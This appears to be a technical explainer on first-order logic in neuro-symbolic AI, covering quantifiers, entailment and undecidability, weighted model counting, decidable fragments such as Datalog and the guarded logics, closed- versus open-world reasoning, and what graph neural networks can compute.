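# First-order logic in neural reasoning systems: predicates, quantifiers and exact inference

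## First-order logic and three kinds of exact inference

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and relations, and for making general statements about them with "for all" and "there exists". Gottlob Frege and Charles Peirce developed it independently in the 1880s, and by the 1940s mathematicians used it as their main language for writing axioms. Computer scientists later adopted it for databases, planning, program verification and artificial intelligence.

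A neural network, by contrast, gets its behavior from a large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Neuro-symbolic AI combines the two approaches. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as a family of methods that learn from data and reason logically at the same time. Networks handle partial and noisy input well, while logic gives conclusions that are true whenever the premises are. People often call the logical half "exact inference", a term that covers at least three calculations, which differ greatly in how much computation they require and in what their answers mean.

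### The language

The standard example in this field is about smoking among friends. *Markov Logic Networks* (Richardson and Domingos) used it to explain how to put weights on logical formulas. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023) worked through a version with three people named Alice, Bob and Carol.

Constants name particular objects, here a for Alice, b for Bob and c for Carol. Predicates stand for properties and relations. Smokes(x) takes one object, and Friends(x,y), which means "x is a friend of y", takes two. The order of the objects matters, so Alice may be a friend of Bob without Bob being a friend of Alice, unless a formula makes friendship mutual. A predicate applied to objects, such as Smokes(a) or Friends(a,b), is an atom, and atoms combine into larger formulas.

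Function symbols let a formula refer to one object in terms of another. MotherOf(a) refers to Alice's mother and MotherOf(MotherOf(a)) to her maternal grandmother, so a single function symbol yields infinitely many names. The smokers example has no function symbols. Its signature, meaning the predicates, constants and function symbols its formulas may use, consists of two predicates and three constants.

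The connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or, including both) and → (if ... then). The arrow is weaker than "if ... then" in English. Smokes(c) → Smokes(b) is false only when Carol smokes and Bob does not. If Carol does not smoke, the formula is true whether or not Bob smokes.

That leaves the two quantifiers, ∀x for "for all x" and ∃x for "there exists an x". With them the rule of the example fits on one line:

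∀x ∀y (Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x,y) → Smokes(y))

In English, the formula means that for all x and y, if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes. Propositional logic, a simpler system with connectives but no variables, needs a separate sentence for every pair of people and more sentences for every newcomer. The quantified rule applies to newcomers unchanged. A formula is closed when a quantifier governs each of its variables, and only closed formulas are true or false without first assigning values to variables. Smokes(x), for example, is neither true nor false until x is assigned to a person.

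### Truth in a structure

So far these are only marks on paper. A structure gives them meaning. It consists of a non-empty domain of objects, an object for each constant, and for each predicate the set of objects (or pairs of objects) of which it holds. The definition of truth in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) then works upward from the smallest parts:

1. An atom is true if its object or pair belongs to the predicate's set.
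2. A formula built with ¬, ∧, ∨ or → gets its truth value from the values of its parts.
3. A formula ∀x φ is true if φ comes out true whichever object x stands for. A formula ∃x φ is true if at least one object makes φ true.

In a structure with Alice, Bob and Carol, only Alice smokes, and the only friendships are that Alice is a friend of Bob and Bob is a friend of Carol. When x is Alice and y is Bob, Smokes(a) and Friends(a,b) are true but Smokes(b) is false, so the implication fails, and one failure makes the whole rule false. If Bob smokes too, the instance for Alice and Bob holds, but the one for Bob and Carol fails. With these friendships and Alice smoking, the rule is true only if all three smoke. It is also true if nobody smokes, because then the "if" part is never true.

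This test used grounding, which replaces variables with particular objects and so turns a quantified formula into many variable-free ones. (The similar phrase "symbol grounding" usually means attaching predicates to data.) Richardson and Domingos's procedure takes the variables one at a time and replaces each formula that contains the variable with one copy per constant. In a finite domain, an existential formula becomes an "or" of its copies. The smokers rule has two variables and there are three people, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 ground instances. Three of these pair a person with themselves (if Alice smokes and is a friend of herself, then Alice smokes) and are always true, so only the other six can rule anything out.

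The predicates have 3 + 9 = 12 ground atoms, three for Smokes and nine for Friends. Each can be true or false, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 structures. If k people smoke, the rule excludes the k(3 − k) possible friendships from a smoker to a non-smoker and leaves the rest free. It therefore holds in 512 structures with no smokers, 384 with one, 384 with two and 512 with three, for a total of 1,792. These counts are correct only if different constants name different people (unique names) and there is nobody else in the domain (domain closure), both of which Richardson and Domingos state as assumptions.

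The order of the quantifiers matters as much as the choice of them. Compare ∀x ∃y Friends(x,y), "everyone is a friend of someone", with ∃y ∀x Friends(x,y), "there is someone of whom everyone is a friend". In the first formula y can be different for each x, while in the second the same y has to work for every x. If Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob of Carol and Carol of Alice, with no other friendships, the first formula is true and the second is false. Among three people there are 2⁹ = 512 possible friendship patterns, counting friendship with oneself. The first formula is true in 343 of them, and the second is true in 169 of those 343. Writing the quantifiers in the wrong order therefore gives a formula that looks almost right but disagrees with the intended one in 174 cases.

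### Entailment, proof and the wait for an answer

Often nobody knows which structure is the real one, and there are only premises to reason from. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every structure in which all the premises are true. For example, Smokes(a), Friends(a,b) and the smokers rule entail Smokes(b). Among the 4,096 structures with three people, 320 satisfy these premises, and Bob smokes in all 320. Carol smokes in 256 of them but not in the other 64, so the premises entail neither Smokes(c) nor ¬Smokes(c).

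But "every structure" includes structures with more than three people, which can change the answer. In an example from Belle, somebody is a friend of Bob, Carol is not, and nobody is their own friend. If Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, Alice must be Bob's friend. If the domain is open, the friend could be someone without a name in the signature, so Friends(a,b) does not follow. A system that checks only the people it has listed will report a conclusion that the premises do not entail.

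Nobody can settle entailment by checking every structure, because there are infinitely many, so logicians use proofs. A deductive system is a set of rules for deriving new formulas from the shape of earlier ones. We can prove Smokes(b) in three short steps by substituting a for x and b for y in the smokers rule, joining Smokes(a) and Friends(a,b) with ∧, and detaching the right-hand side of the arrow. A machine can check each step without interpreting the predicates.

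Two properties connect proof with truth. A deductive system is sound if it proves only conclusions that the premises entail. It is complete if it proves all of them. Soundness is the easier one to show: go through the rules one by one and confirm that none leads from true formulas to a false one. Kurt Gödel proved completeness for first-order logic in his 1929 dissertation. Leon Henkin later gave the version of the argument that most textbooks use. It shows that any set of formulas from which no contradiction follows is true in some structure, and it builds that structure out of the language's own constants, adding a new constant as a witness for each "there exists". If the premises do not prove a conclusion, then the premises plus its negation are free of contradiction, so some structure makes them all true, and in that structure the conclusion is false. The premises therefore did not entail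 it. (Gödel's more famous incompleteness theorems of 1931 are about something else, namely what a given set of axioms can prove about arithmetic.)

Completeness means that every entailed conclusion has a proof, but it does not supply a method for telling whether a conclusion is entailed. In their 1928 textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the search for such a method the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected it to succeed. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there is no such method, meaning no mechanical procedure with finitely many exact instructions that takes any first-order formula and always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Hilbert and Ackermann cut their optimistic sentence from the textbook's next edition.

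First-order entailment is "semi-decidable", which means that a program can confirm every entailment that holds but may never answer when one doesn't. The program generates all possible proofs from the premises, one after another, and stops if it reaches a proof of the conclusion. While it is still running, the user cannot tell whether it will find a proof later or none exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* puts it, finding a proof brings certainty, "whereas failure leaves us uncertain". Nor can anyone calculate a safe time limit in advance for every case. If they could, running the program until the limit and answering "no" if it had found no proof would be the method that Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

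A program can search for a counterexample while it searches for a proof, trying all structures with one person, then two, then three. This gives a "no" answer whenever there is a finite counterexample, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose everyone is a friend of someone, friends of friends are friends, and nobody is their own friend. These premises don't entail Smokes(a), since they don't mention smoking, but they are true only in infinite domains. In a finite domain, a trail that leads from each person to a friend must eventually return to somebody already on it, and the premise about friends of friends then makes that person their own friend. Both searches therefore run forever without finding anything. A cleverer program could handle this particular case, but no program can handle every case. This includes programs that use a neural network to try promising steps first, which may find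 a proof in seconds instead of days but are still mechanical procedures.

In practice, a theorem prover therefore needs a time limit and a third possible answer, "unknown", which does not mean "no". The alternative is to restrict the language to a fragment in which the prover can always reach an answer. Most neuro-symbolic systems do this. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) compares 26 systems in a table, and four of them use unrestricted first-order logic.

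### Three calculations with one name

Exact inference means computing the answer that the semantics defines, without approximation. For "Does Bob smoke?", that answer could be whether "Bob smokes" is true in a known structure, whether it follows from a set of premises, or how probable it is.

Evaluation in a known finite structure takes the least computation of the three. The program has the full list of who smokes and who is whose friend, and it computes the truth value of a formula by the steps given earlier, much as a database answers a query. It always finishes, and its running time depends on the number of people and the number of variables. With 1,000 people, checking the smokers rule by brute force requires looking at a million pairs, and checking a rule with three variables, such as "friends of friends are friends", requires looking at a billion triples.

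Proving entailment differs from evaluation because there is no list to consult. Suppose the premises are that Alice or Carol smokes, that both are friends of Bob, and that the smokers rule holds. Bob must then smoke, because the rule implies that he does if Alice smokes and also if Carol smokes. The proof doesn't need to establish which of them smokes. Evaluation can't be used here because the premises leave many structures possible. The two calculations can also easily give opposite answers. In the structure described above, where only Alice smokes and Alice is a friend of Bob, evaluation gives "false" for Smokes(b), but the premises Smokes(a), Friends(a,b) and the rule entail Smokes(b). These results are consistent because that structure breaks the rule, and entailment only concerns structures in which all the premises are true.

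Contradictory premises entail everything, and this weakness of entailment matters a lot when a neural network supplies the facts. If an image classifier wrongly labels Bob a non-smoker, the premises become Smokes(a), Friends(a,b), ¬Smokes(b) and the rule. No structure satisfies all four, so every conclusion holds vacuously in all the structures that do. The premises now entail both that Carol smokes and that she doesn't. Richardson and Domingos remark that this danger makes it necessary to work painstakingly on a knowledge base, but no amount of care will make a trained classifier free of errors.

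Probability lets us keep the rule while allowing for doubt about the facts. We calculate with weighted model counting, which gives every structure a weight and adds up the weights of those that satisfy a formula. For example, suppose Alice smokes with probability 0.6 and Bob, independently, with probability 0.3, and Alice is certainly a friend of Bob. The only ground instance of the rule that matters is then Smokes(a) → Smokes(b). Each row of the table is one possible structure, and its weight is the product of the probabilities of its two atoms, Smokes(a) and Smokes(b).

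| Smokes(a) | Smokes(b) | Weight | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | yes |
| true | false | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | no |
| false | true | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | yes |
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | yes |

The rows that satisfy the rule weigh 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.58. Bob smokes in two of them, with a total weight of 0.30. The probability that Bob smokes, given that the rule holds, is therefore 0.30 / 0.58, or about 0.52. In general, for a knowledge base KB and a query q:

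P(q given KB) = WMC(KB ∧ q) / WMC(KB)

Here WMC stands for the weighted model count. The rule raises Bob's probability from 0.3 to 0.52 and lowers Alice's from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.58, or about 0.31. The drop in Alice's probability surprises people who think a rule works only from left to right. It happens because the rule removes the heaviest row in the table, where Alice smokes and Bob does not, and that row held most of the weight on Alice smoking.

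De Smet and De Raedt argue that nearly all neuro-symbolic inference has this form. A "belief function", usually computed by a network, gives each structure a weight, and a "logic function" selects the structures that satisfy the formula. Inference sums the products of the two functions, or integrates them when some quantities are continuous. In the table, the belief function is the column of weights and the logic function is the yes or no beside it.

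Exactness here concerns only the arithmetic. If the 0.6 came from a badly trained network, the 0.52 is still calculated exactly, but from a bad number. The rule need not be true either. Richardson and Domingos point out that all the formulas in their smokers example are false as universal statements, since some smokers do have friends who don't smoke. Their Markov logic network therefore gives each formula a weight w and multiplies the weight of a structure by e^w for every ground instance of the formula that the structure satisfies. A structure that breaks the rule becomes less probable but not impossible. In their example, the smokers rule has a weight of 1.1, and e^1.1 is about 3, so applying it to the table triples the three rows that satisfy the rule and leaves the fourth at 0.42. Exact inference then gives Bob a probability of about 0.42, between the 0.3 of no rule and the 0.52 of a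 strict one.

Such numbers are commonly misread in two ways. The first is to confuse the probability that the implication is true, which is 0.58, with the probability that Bob smokes if Alice does. The latter is 0.3 before the rule is added, because the two atoms are independent. The second involves quantified rules, such as the smokers rule, which Belle considers with a probability of 4/5. Under the usual semantics, this means that the rule holds without exception in structures that carry 80 percent of the weight, but most people would take it to mean that 80 percent of smokers' friends smoke. If every possible structure contains at least one smoker with a non-smoking friend, the rule's probability is zero, however well it fits the population. Belle notes that most systems in this field ignore the difference between these two readings.

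Weighted model counting over a finite set of atoms always finishes in principle, but each additional atom doubles the number of rows in the table. Three people give 12 atoms and 4,096 rows, while ten people give 110 atoms and about 1.3 × 10³³ rows, too many for any computer to list. Exact inference in Markov networks is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and at least as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula can be true. Practical systems compile the formula into a circuit or exploit symmetry among the objects, but how well this works depends heavily on the formula.

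### Where neural networks enter

A neural network can contribute to logical reasoning in three ways: it can supply the predicates, for example by estimating the probability of Smokes(a) from a photograph; it can propose formulas, either rules learned from data or translations of English sentences; and it can guide the search for a proof. Researchers wanted to combine logic with learning from data because each had strengths the other lacked. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an "advice taker", a program that would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language, probably part of first-order logic, and that people could improve just by telling it things. But measurements are noisy and most rules have exceptions. Learning from data dealt with noise much better, but McCarthy later objected that neural networks suffered from a "propositional fixation": their concepts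 were combinations of fixed features, so they could not express statements about all x and y. *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* presents the integration of logic with neural networks as a reply to that objection, and working systems have since been built on the idea. *REASON* (2026), a paper on speeding up such systems, treats first-order logic and propositional satisfiability solving as their logical backbone and lists pairings of language models with first-order logic for uses such as theorem proving. It is less clear now than in McCarthy's day that networks need logic. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, write that the results of purely neural systems since 2017 have raised questions about whether neuro-symbolic methods can compete, above all in language and vision.

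## Choosing a fragment: what can be said and what can be computed

Anyone who combines logic with a neural network has to decide how much of first-order logic to use. A restricted fragment can make inference much easier, but it cannot express some facts. The choice also determines which predicates the network has to supply, so it should come before training.

### What quantifiers add

For a fixed, finite list of people, propositional logic can express everything that first-order logic can, but at greater length. ∀x ∃y Friends(x,y) becomes three clauses of three atoms each for three people, and 1,000 clauses of 1,000 atoms each for 1,000 people. The shorter form also helps learning. As Marra, Dumančić and colleagues explain in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (2024), all ground instances of a rule share one weight. A system therefore learns a single weight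 for the smokers rule and can apply it to people who were not in the training data.

Quantifiers also allow reasoning about individuals without names. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026), in *The Triguarded Fragment*, give an example from geography. Its facts mention Germany, Poland, Lithuania, the Baltic Sea and the North Sea, and they list only Lithuania as a Baltic state. One of its rules is that every Baltic state borders a Baltic state that does not border Poland:

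∀x (BalticState(x) → ∃y (Borders(x,y) ∧ BalticState(y) ∧ ¬Borders(y,poland)))

So Lithuania has such a neighbor, and the other rules exclude everything on the list. Poland, for instance, cannot be a Baltic state, because it would need a neighbor that does not border it, and borders are mutual. The unnamed neighbor needs its own Baltic neighbor that does not border Poland. Lithuania borders Poland, so there must be a second unnamed state. The premises entail that at least two more Baltic states exist (in reality, Latvia and Estonia) without naming either. This works because the choice of y depends on x, so the rule applies again to each new state.

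### What first-order logic cannot express

Some simple facts have no first-order formula at all. "Carol is at most two steps from Alice" does have one:

Friends(a,c) ∨ ∃z (Friends(a,z) ∧ Friends(z,c))

Longer formulas can cover three steps or any other fixed number. But no formula expresses reachability, "some chain of friends, however long, leads from Alice to Carol". *The Power of the Depth of Iteration in Defining Relations by Induction* traces this observation to Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman in 1979. First-order formulas cannot express reachability because they can describe only local parts of a structure, as *First-Order Model Checking on Generalisations of Pushdown Graphs* (2012) explains.

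First-order logic also cannot express "the number of people is even" or "most people smoke", which can be shown with a game between two players, the spoiler and the duplicator. They play p rounds on two structures. In each round, the spoiler picks an object in either structure and the duplicator picks one in the other. The duplicator wins if, at the end, the same predicates hold of the corresponding picks in both structures and the same picks are repeated. According to *First order convergence and roots* (2014), the duplicator has a winning strategy exactly when the two structures satisfy the same sentences of quantifier depth at most p, where depth is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another.

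No first-order sentence that uses only equality can express "the number of people is even". Consider a proposed sentence of quantifier depth 3, and a three-round game played on a room of three people and a room of four. Whenever the spoiler picks someone new, the duplicator picks someone new in the other room. When the spoiler picks someone already chosen, the duplicator picks that person's counterpart. The duplicator can't run out of people in three rounds, so the sentence has the same truth value in both rooms and is wrong about one of them. A sentence of depth p fails in the same way on rooms of p and p + 1 people.

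The strategy also shows that first-order logic cannot express "most". One group has four smokers and three non-smokers, and another has three smokers and four non-smokers. The duplicator answers smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, and three rounds are again too few to reveal the difference.

For reachability there is a partial remedy, which is to add a predicate Reach and two rules about it:

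∀x ∀y (Friends(x,y) → Reach(x,y))

∀x ∀y ∀z (Reach(x,y) ∧ Friends(y,z) → Reach(x,z))

These two rules entail Reach(a,c) whenever a chain of friends leads from Alice to Carol. They never entail ¬Reach(a,c), because a structure in which Reach holds of every pair satisfies both rules. *Simulating reachability using first-order logic* (2009) gives theorem provers further axioms of this kind, for checking programs that use linked data structures. It also proves that no set of axioms a program could list is enough to derive everything that is true of real reachability.

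### Seven options and their costs

Logicians usually measure how hard a fragment is to compute with by the complexity of its satisfiability problem, which is deciding whether a given formula is true in some structure. Entailment reduces to this problem, since premises entail a conclusion exactly when no structure satisfies both the premises and the conclusion's negation. The complexities below are for the worst case and, except in the row for Datalog, depend on the length of the input.

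| Option | What it allows | Cost of inference | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full first-order logic | All predicates, quantifiers and function symbols | Semi-decidable: the search may never end | Mathematics, program verification |
| One-place predicates only | Properties such as Smokes(x), but no relations | NEXPTIME-complete | Rules about categories |
| Two variables | Any formula that uses only x and y | NEXPTIME-complete | Relations between pairs |
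| Bernays-Schönfinkel class | Any number of variables, with every ∃ before every ∀; no function symbols | NEXPTIME-complete | Constraints on a known set of objects |
| Guarded formulas | Quantifiers limited to objects that some atom relates | 2EXPTIME-complete; EXPTIME-complete if predicates have a fixed maximum number of places | Database queries with background rules |
| Description logics | Classes and two-place relations | In EXPTIME for many standard ones | Large terminologies |
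| Datalog | If-then rules, including recursive ones | Polynomial in the number of facts, for fixed rules | Reachability, derived database facts |

One-place predicates show where this complexity comes from. With Smokes, Coughs and Exercises, there are 2³ = 8 types of people. Without an equality sign, no formula can distinguish two people of the same type, so only the set of types that occur matters, and there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible sets. Ten predicates give 1,024 types and a number of possible sets with 309 digits. NEXPTIME roughly means that a program that guessed the right set could check it in exponential time. EXPTIME means exponential time without the guess, and 2EXPTIME has an exponential in the exponent. *Separateness of Variables* (2019) gives NEXPTIME-completeness for both this fragment and the Bernays-Schönfinkel class.

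In the Bernays-Schönfinkel class, a program gives a new name to each object that a leading ∃ introduces, which leaves a statement about all objects. That statement stays true when unnamed objects are removed. So if the premises are true in some structure, they are also true in one that contains only the named objects, and the program can ground them and call a propositional solver. With three names and a fourth from an ∃, "friends of friends are friends" has 4³ = 64 ground instances. "Everyone is a friend of someone" is not in the class, because its ∃ comes after its ∀.

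That formula fits into two variables, and so does the smokers rule. Reusing a variable allows longer chains. For example, ∃y (Friends(x,y) ∧ ∃x (Friends(y,x) ∧ Smokes(x))) means that x has a friend who has a friend who smokes. But "friends of friends are friends" needs three variables. *One-dimensional fragment of first-order logic* (2014) reports that the two-variable fragment remains NEXPTIME-complete when quantifiers can count, as in "at least three". Two-variable logic is also used to measure what graph neural networks can compute, and it allows fast exact counting over interchangeable objects.

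Guarded formulas may use more variables, but each quantifier needs a guard, which is an atom containing all the free variables of the formula that the quantifier governs. The smokers rule qualifies when rewritten as ∀x ∀y (Friends(x,y) → (Smokes(x) → Smokes(y))), with Friends(x,y) as the guard. "Friends of friends are friends" does not, since no atom in it contains x, y and z together. *The Adjacent Fragment and Quine's Limits of Decision* (Bednarczyk, Kojelis and Pratt-Hartmann, 2024) gives the general complexity as 2EXPTIME-complete. Kieroński and colleagues combine guarded and two-variable logic by requiring guards only for formulas with three or more free variables. The combined logic is still decidable, meaning that some program always stops with the right answer, but unrestricted use of equality makes it undecidable.

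A fragment has to cover the queries as well as the rules. *Querying the Guarded Fragment* (Bárány, Gottlob and Otto, 2014) studies database queries against guarded rules, where the query itself may not be guarded. In two-variable logic, satisfiability is decidable, but answering ordinary database queries that join several atoms with "and" is undecidable.

Description logics are languages for defining classes, with notation that mostly avoids variables. Kieroński and colleagues first write the Baltic rules in a description logic. Many standard description logics translate into both the two-variable and the guarded fragment, and efficient reasoners exist for them. The worst cases in the table are also less of a concern when there are few rules and many facts. When the rules are fixed and only the set of facts grows, reasoning in Kieroński and colleagues' combined fragment is NP-complete, in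 line with basic expressive description logics.

### How Datalog gains recursion

Datalog is a database language of facts and if-then rules without function symbols. Each rule draws one positive conclusion from a conjunction of conditions. The two Reach rules are already Datalog, but their meaning changes. Datalog interprets them in the least model, the smallest set of atoms that contains the facts and satisfies the rules, so Reach holds only where it follows from the facts and rules.

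Suppose Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob of Carol and Carol of Dan, with no other friendships. The program applies the rules until nothing new appears:

1. The three friendships give Reach(a,b), Reach(b,c) and Reach(c,d).
2. Extending each by one friendship adds Reach(a,c) and Reach(b,d).
3. Another extension adds Reach(a,d).
4. Nothing new follows, so the program stops.

Reach(d,a) is not in the result, so it is false, which could never be derived from the same rules in ordinary first-order logic. The number of rounds is also easy to bound, since 1,000 people give at most a million Reach atoms and every round except the last adds at least one. Belle similarly notes in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that capturing cycles in graphs ordinarily takes second-order logic, but that a non-monotonic semantics, in which new information can overturn old conclusions, can also do it.

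Pure Datalog cannot state that Alice or Carol smokes, that Carol does not smoke, or that everyone has some unnamed friend. It also cannot define "most people smoke", because its derivations stay valid when new facts arrive, whereas adding enough non-smokers would make that statement false. Answer set programming extends Datalog's rules with negation and can express "a or b", but as Marra and colleagues show, a program may then have two "stable models", one with a and one with b, instead of a single result.

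### The same query, False or Unknown

Least models are an example of a closed world, in which whatever a system cannot derive is false, whereas in an open world it is unknown. For example, the query Smokes(c) cannot be derived from the facts Smokes(a) and Friends(a,b) and the smokers rule, so it is false in a closed world and unknown in an open one.

The program starts from the two facts and derives only Smokes(b). It does not derive Smokes(c), so the answer is False under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is Unknown, because the premises entail neither Smokes(c) nor its negation, as the previous section showed.

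If the fact Friends(b,c) is added, both systems answer True. The closed-world system must retract its earlier answer to do so, while the open-world system had left the question undecided. This difference matters when a network supplies the facts. If a detector misses a friendship in a photograph, a closed-world system treats the omission as evidence that Carol does not smoke.

A designer can close only part of an open world. One of Belle's examples is a formula under which Alice and Bob smoke and nobody else does. Circumscription is a more general method that makes chosen predicates true of as few objects as possible. Lutz and Manière (2024) prove in *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic* that two-variable and guarded logic remain decidable with circumscription if only one-place predicates are minimized, though the complexity rises. The choice of semantics also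 affects training. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) point out in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* that the same formula can lead to very different networks under different semantics.

### Names and domains

Whether different names must refer to different objects is a separate decision. In the Baltic example, Germany borders the North Sea, and a Baltic state borders no sea except the Baltic. These premises imply that Germany is not a Baltic state only if the two seas are different, so Kieroński and colleagues add northSea ≠ balticSea as a premise. Under a unique names assumption, this inequality would hold automatically. That assumption is risky when the names come from text, where "Robert" and "Bob" may refer to the same person.

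The domain may be a fixed list or unknown, and an unknown domain may be infinite. Allowing infinite domains doesn't change what is entailed in the two-variable and guarded fragments, because any satisfiable formula in them is true in some finite structure. The previous section had three premises that can all be true only in an infinite domain: everyone is a friend of someone, friends of friends are friends, and nobody is their own friend. The Bernays-Schönfinkel class excludes the first premise, and the two-variable and guarded fragments exclude the second.

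Probabilities are harder to extend to infinite domains. In *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains*, Singla and Domingos (2012) consider a rule that exactly one person loves each person. If everyone in an infinite population is equally likely to be the one who loves Anna, each must have probability 0, because infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to more than 1. But then the probabilities add up to 0 instead of 1, so no probability distribution fits the rule. Singla and Domingos show that a distribution does exist if each ground atom shares ground clauses with only finitely many others. The smokers rule fails this condition in an infinite population, because Smokes(a) shares a ground clause with Smokes(b) for every other person b. A distribution may still exist, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

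### Is it really first-order logic?

Vaishak Belle argues that most neuro-symbolic systems use an "essentially propositional" language. Designers fix a finite list of constants in advance and rarely allow function symbols. The network's outputs are then probabilities or soft truth values for a finite set of propositions, and the quantifiers are "syntactic sugar", a shorthand for long propositional formulas. Belle grants that this shorthand simplifies models and sometimes speeds up inference, but objects that researchers prove properties only for finite structures even though they want their systems to generalize to unforeseen examples.

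Derkinderen and colleagues write that nearly all neuro-symbolic models define their semantics through propositional representations. The models' syntax is usually more expressive. In a table of 22 systems, Marra and colleagues classify the syntax of 11 as first-order, nine as relational (first-order without function symbols) and only two as propositional. They also note that the field focuses on finite domains, where grounding turns any of these languages into propositional logic. Many applications used propositional logic directly. *Survey on Applications of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found it in 13 application areas and first-order logic in two, language generation and dialogue systems.

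The argument for finite domains is that they make inference feasible, because a program can ground the rules, weigh every structure and be sure of finishing. Singla and Domingos call the restriction to finite domains "seldom a problem in practice", although their paper is about removing it. De Smet and De Raedt's definition of neuro-symbolic inference covers infinite spaces, but Derkinderen and colleagues reply that integrating over the whole space is generally infeasible. Even finite grounding can be wasteful. In their example, a rule defines the sum of two handwritten digits, each shown in an image. Grounding the rule over ten values for each digit and 19 sums gives 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 instances. A prover that starts from the query needs one instance if the sum is 0 and five if it is 4.

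This defense is convincing where the list is complete, as with the digits in an image or the accounts in a database. It is much weaker where an unlisted object could change the answer, such as a friend of Bob's who is not on file. Inference can also be guaranteed to end without a finite list. Two-variable and guarded logic allow unnamed individuals and still always reach an answer. Belle also describes a result for rules that are "or" statements about all objects, with queries about named ones. Names that appear in neither the rules nor the query all behave alike, so searching finitely many finite structures settles entailment even in an infinite domain. These methods decide entailment, though, while networks mostly output probabilities. BLOG, a probabilistic language that Belle cites as an exception, allows function symbols and an infinite domain, but its quantifiers must range over finite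 sets for inference to terminate. So a designer who needs exact probabilities will usually have to accept a finite list, while one who needs only entailments has more options than most current systems use.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write the rules and the expected questions in plain English before choosing a notation. Mark every "most", every "even number" and every chain of unlimited length, since first-order logic cannot express them.
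2. If chains are essential and the rules draw only definite conclusions, start with Datalog. Compute majorities outside the logic or in an extension that can count.
3. Ask whether an object that nobody has listed could change an answer. If not, fix the domain and ground the rules. If so, try a description logic, then two-variable or guarded logic, and check that the questions fit the fragment too.
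4. Decide for each predicate whether a missing fact means "false" or "unknown", and whether two names can refer to one object.
5. Estimate the size of the grounding. If it is too large, use a prover that works backward from the query.
6. Test the system on a few queries whose correct answer is Unknown. If it returns False, it is assuming a closed world, whether or not anyone chose one.

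## Which formulas a neural network can compute

A network that answers yes or no about each person in a friendship graph computes the same kind of function as a formula with one free variable, such as "x has at least two friends who smoke". This makes logic useful for comparing what different architectures can compute. If no setting of the weights makes a network agree with a formula, no amount of training or data will teach it that formula. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) count a network as agreeing with a formula only if the two give the same answer on every node of every graph, whatever its size.

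### Message passing as counting

A graph neural network stores a vector of numbers for each node and updates all the vectors in rounds, or layers. In layer i, the vector of node v becomes

hᵢ(v) = COM(hᵢ₋₁(v), AGG{hᵢ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbor of v})

AGG combines the neighbors' vectors, often by summing them, and COM merges the result with the node's own vector. The braces denote an unordered collection that can contain repeated elements.

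Suppose friendship is mutual, and each person's vector holds a 1 if they smoke and a 0 if they don't. Alice's friends are Bob, Carol and Dan, of whom Bob and Carol smoke, so the sum over her friends is 2. COM then subtracts 1 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. With one smoking friend the result would be 0, and with three it would be 2 before clipping and 1 after. The new number is therefore 1 exactly when this formula is true of x:

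∃≥2 y (Friends(x,y) ∧ Smokes(y))

The next layer can treat that number as a predicate, for example to find people with at least two friends who each have at least two smoking friends. In Barceló and colleagues' construction, the vector has one entry per subformula, and the number of layers depends on how deeply the quantifiers nest.

Formulas of this kind make up graded modal logic. They are built from node labels such as Smokes(x) with ¬, ∧ and quantifiers of the form "at least N neighbors of x satisfy φ". Graded modal logic is a guarded logic, with the edge predicate as the guard, and it corresponds to a standard description logic. Barceló and colleagues proved that, among the node properties that first-order logic can express, message-passing networks compute exactly those of graded modal logic. No choice of AGG and COM lets a network compute a first-order property outside this logic.

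The qualifier "that first-order logic can express" matters because a network can also use sums to compute properties that first-order logic cannot express. For example, *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a network can test whether a node has twice as many neighbors with one label as with another by comparing two sums.

The choice of AGG also affects which formulas a network can compute. If AGG takes the mean instead of the sum, one smoker among two friends and two smokers among four both give 0.5, so the count is lost. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) reports that the first-order properties mean-aggregation networks can compute are those of ordinary modal logic, which can express "some neighbor" but not "at least two neighbors".

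### Adding a view of the whole graph

Message passing fails on some very simple formulas, such as "x smokes and somebody coughs":

Smokes(x) ∧ ∃y Coughs(y)

A network with L layers cannot evaluate the formula correctly on every chain of L + 2 smokers. The formula is false of the first person if nobody in the chain coughs, but true if the last person does. Information travels only one edge per layer, and the last person is L + 1 edges away, so the network computes the same vector for the first person in both cases and gets one of them wrong. Adding layers only lengthens the chain needed to make the network fail. If the person who coughs has no connection to x at all, no number of layers is enough.

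Adding a readout solves this problem. In each layer, the network then also combines the vectors of all nodes in the graph and passes the result to every node. It can decide the example in one layer by summing everyone's Coughs entry. A network with readouts can also compute "somebody who is not a friend of x has at least two coughing friends". It counts the people with at least two coughing friends, first in the whole graph and then among the friends of x. If the counts are five and three, two of these people are not friends of x, so the formula is true.

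Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with readouts can compute every formula of C², the two-variable logic with counting quantifiers. They left open whether C² covers all the first-order properties that such networks can compute.

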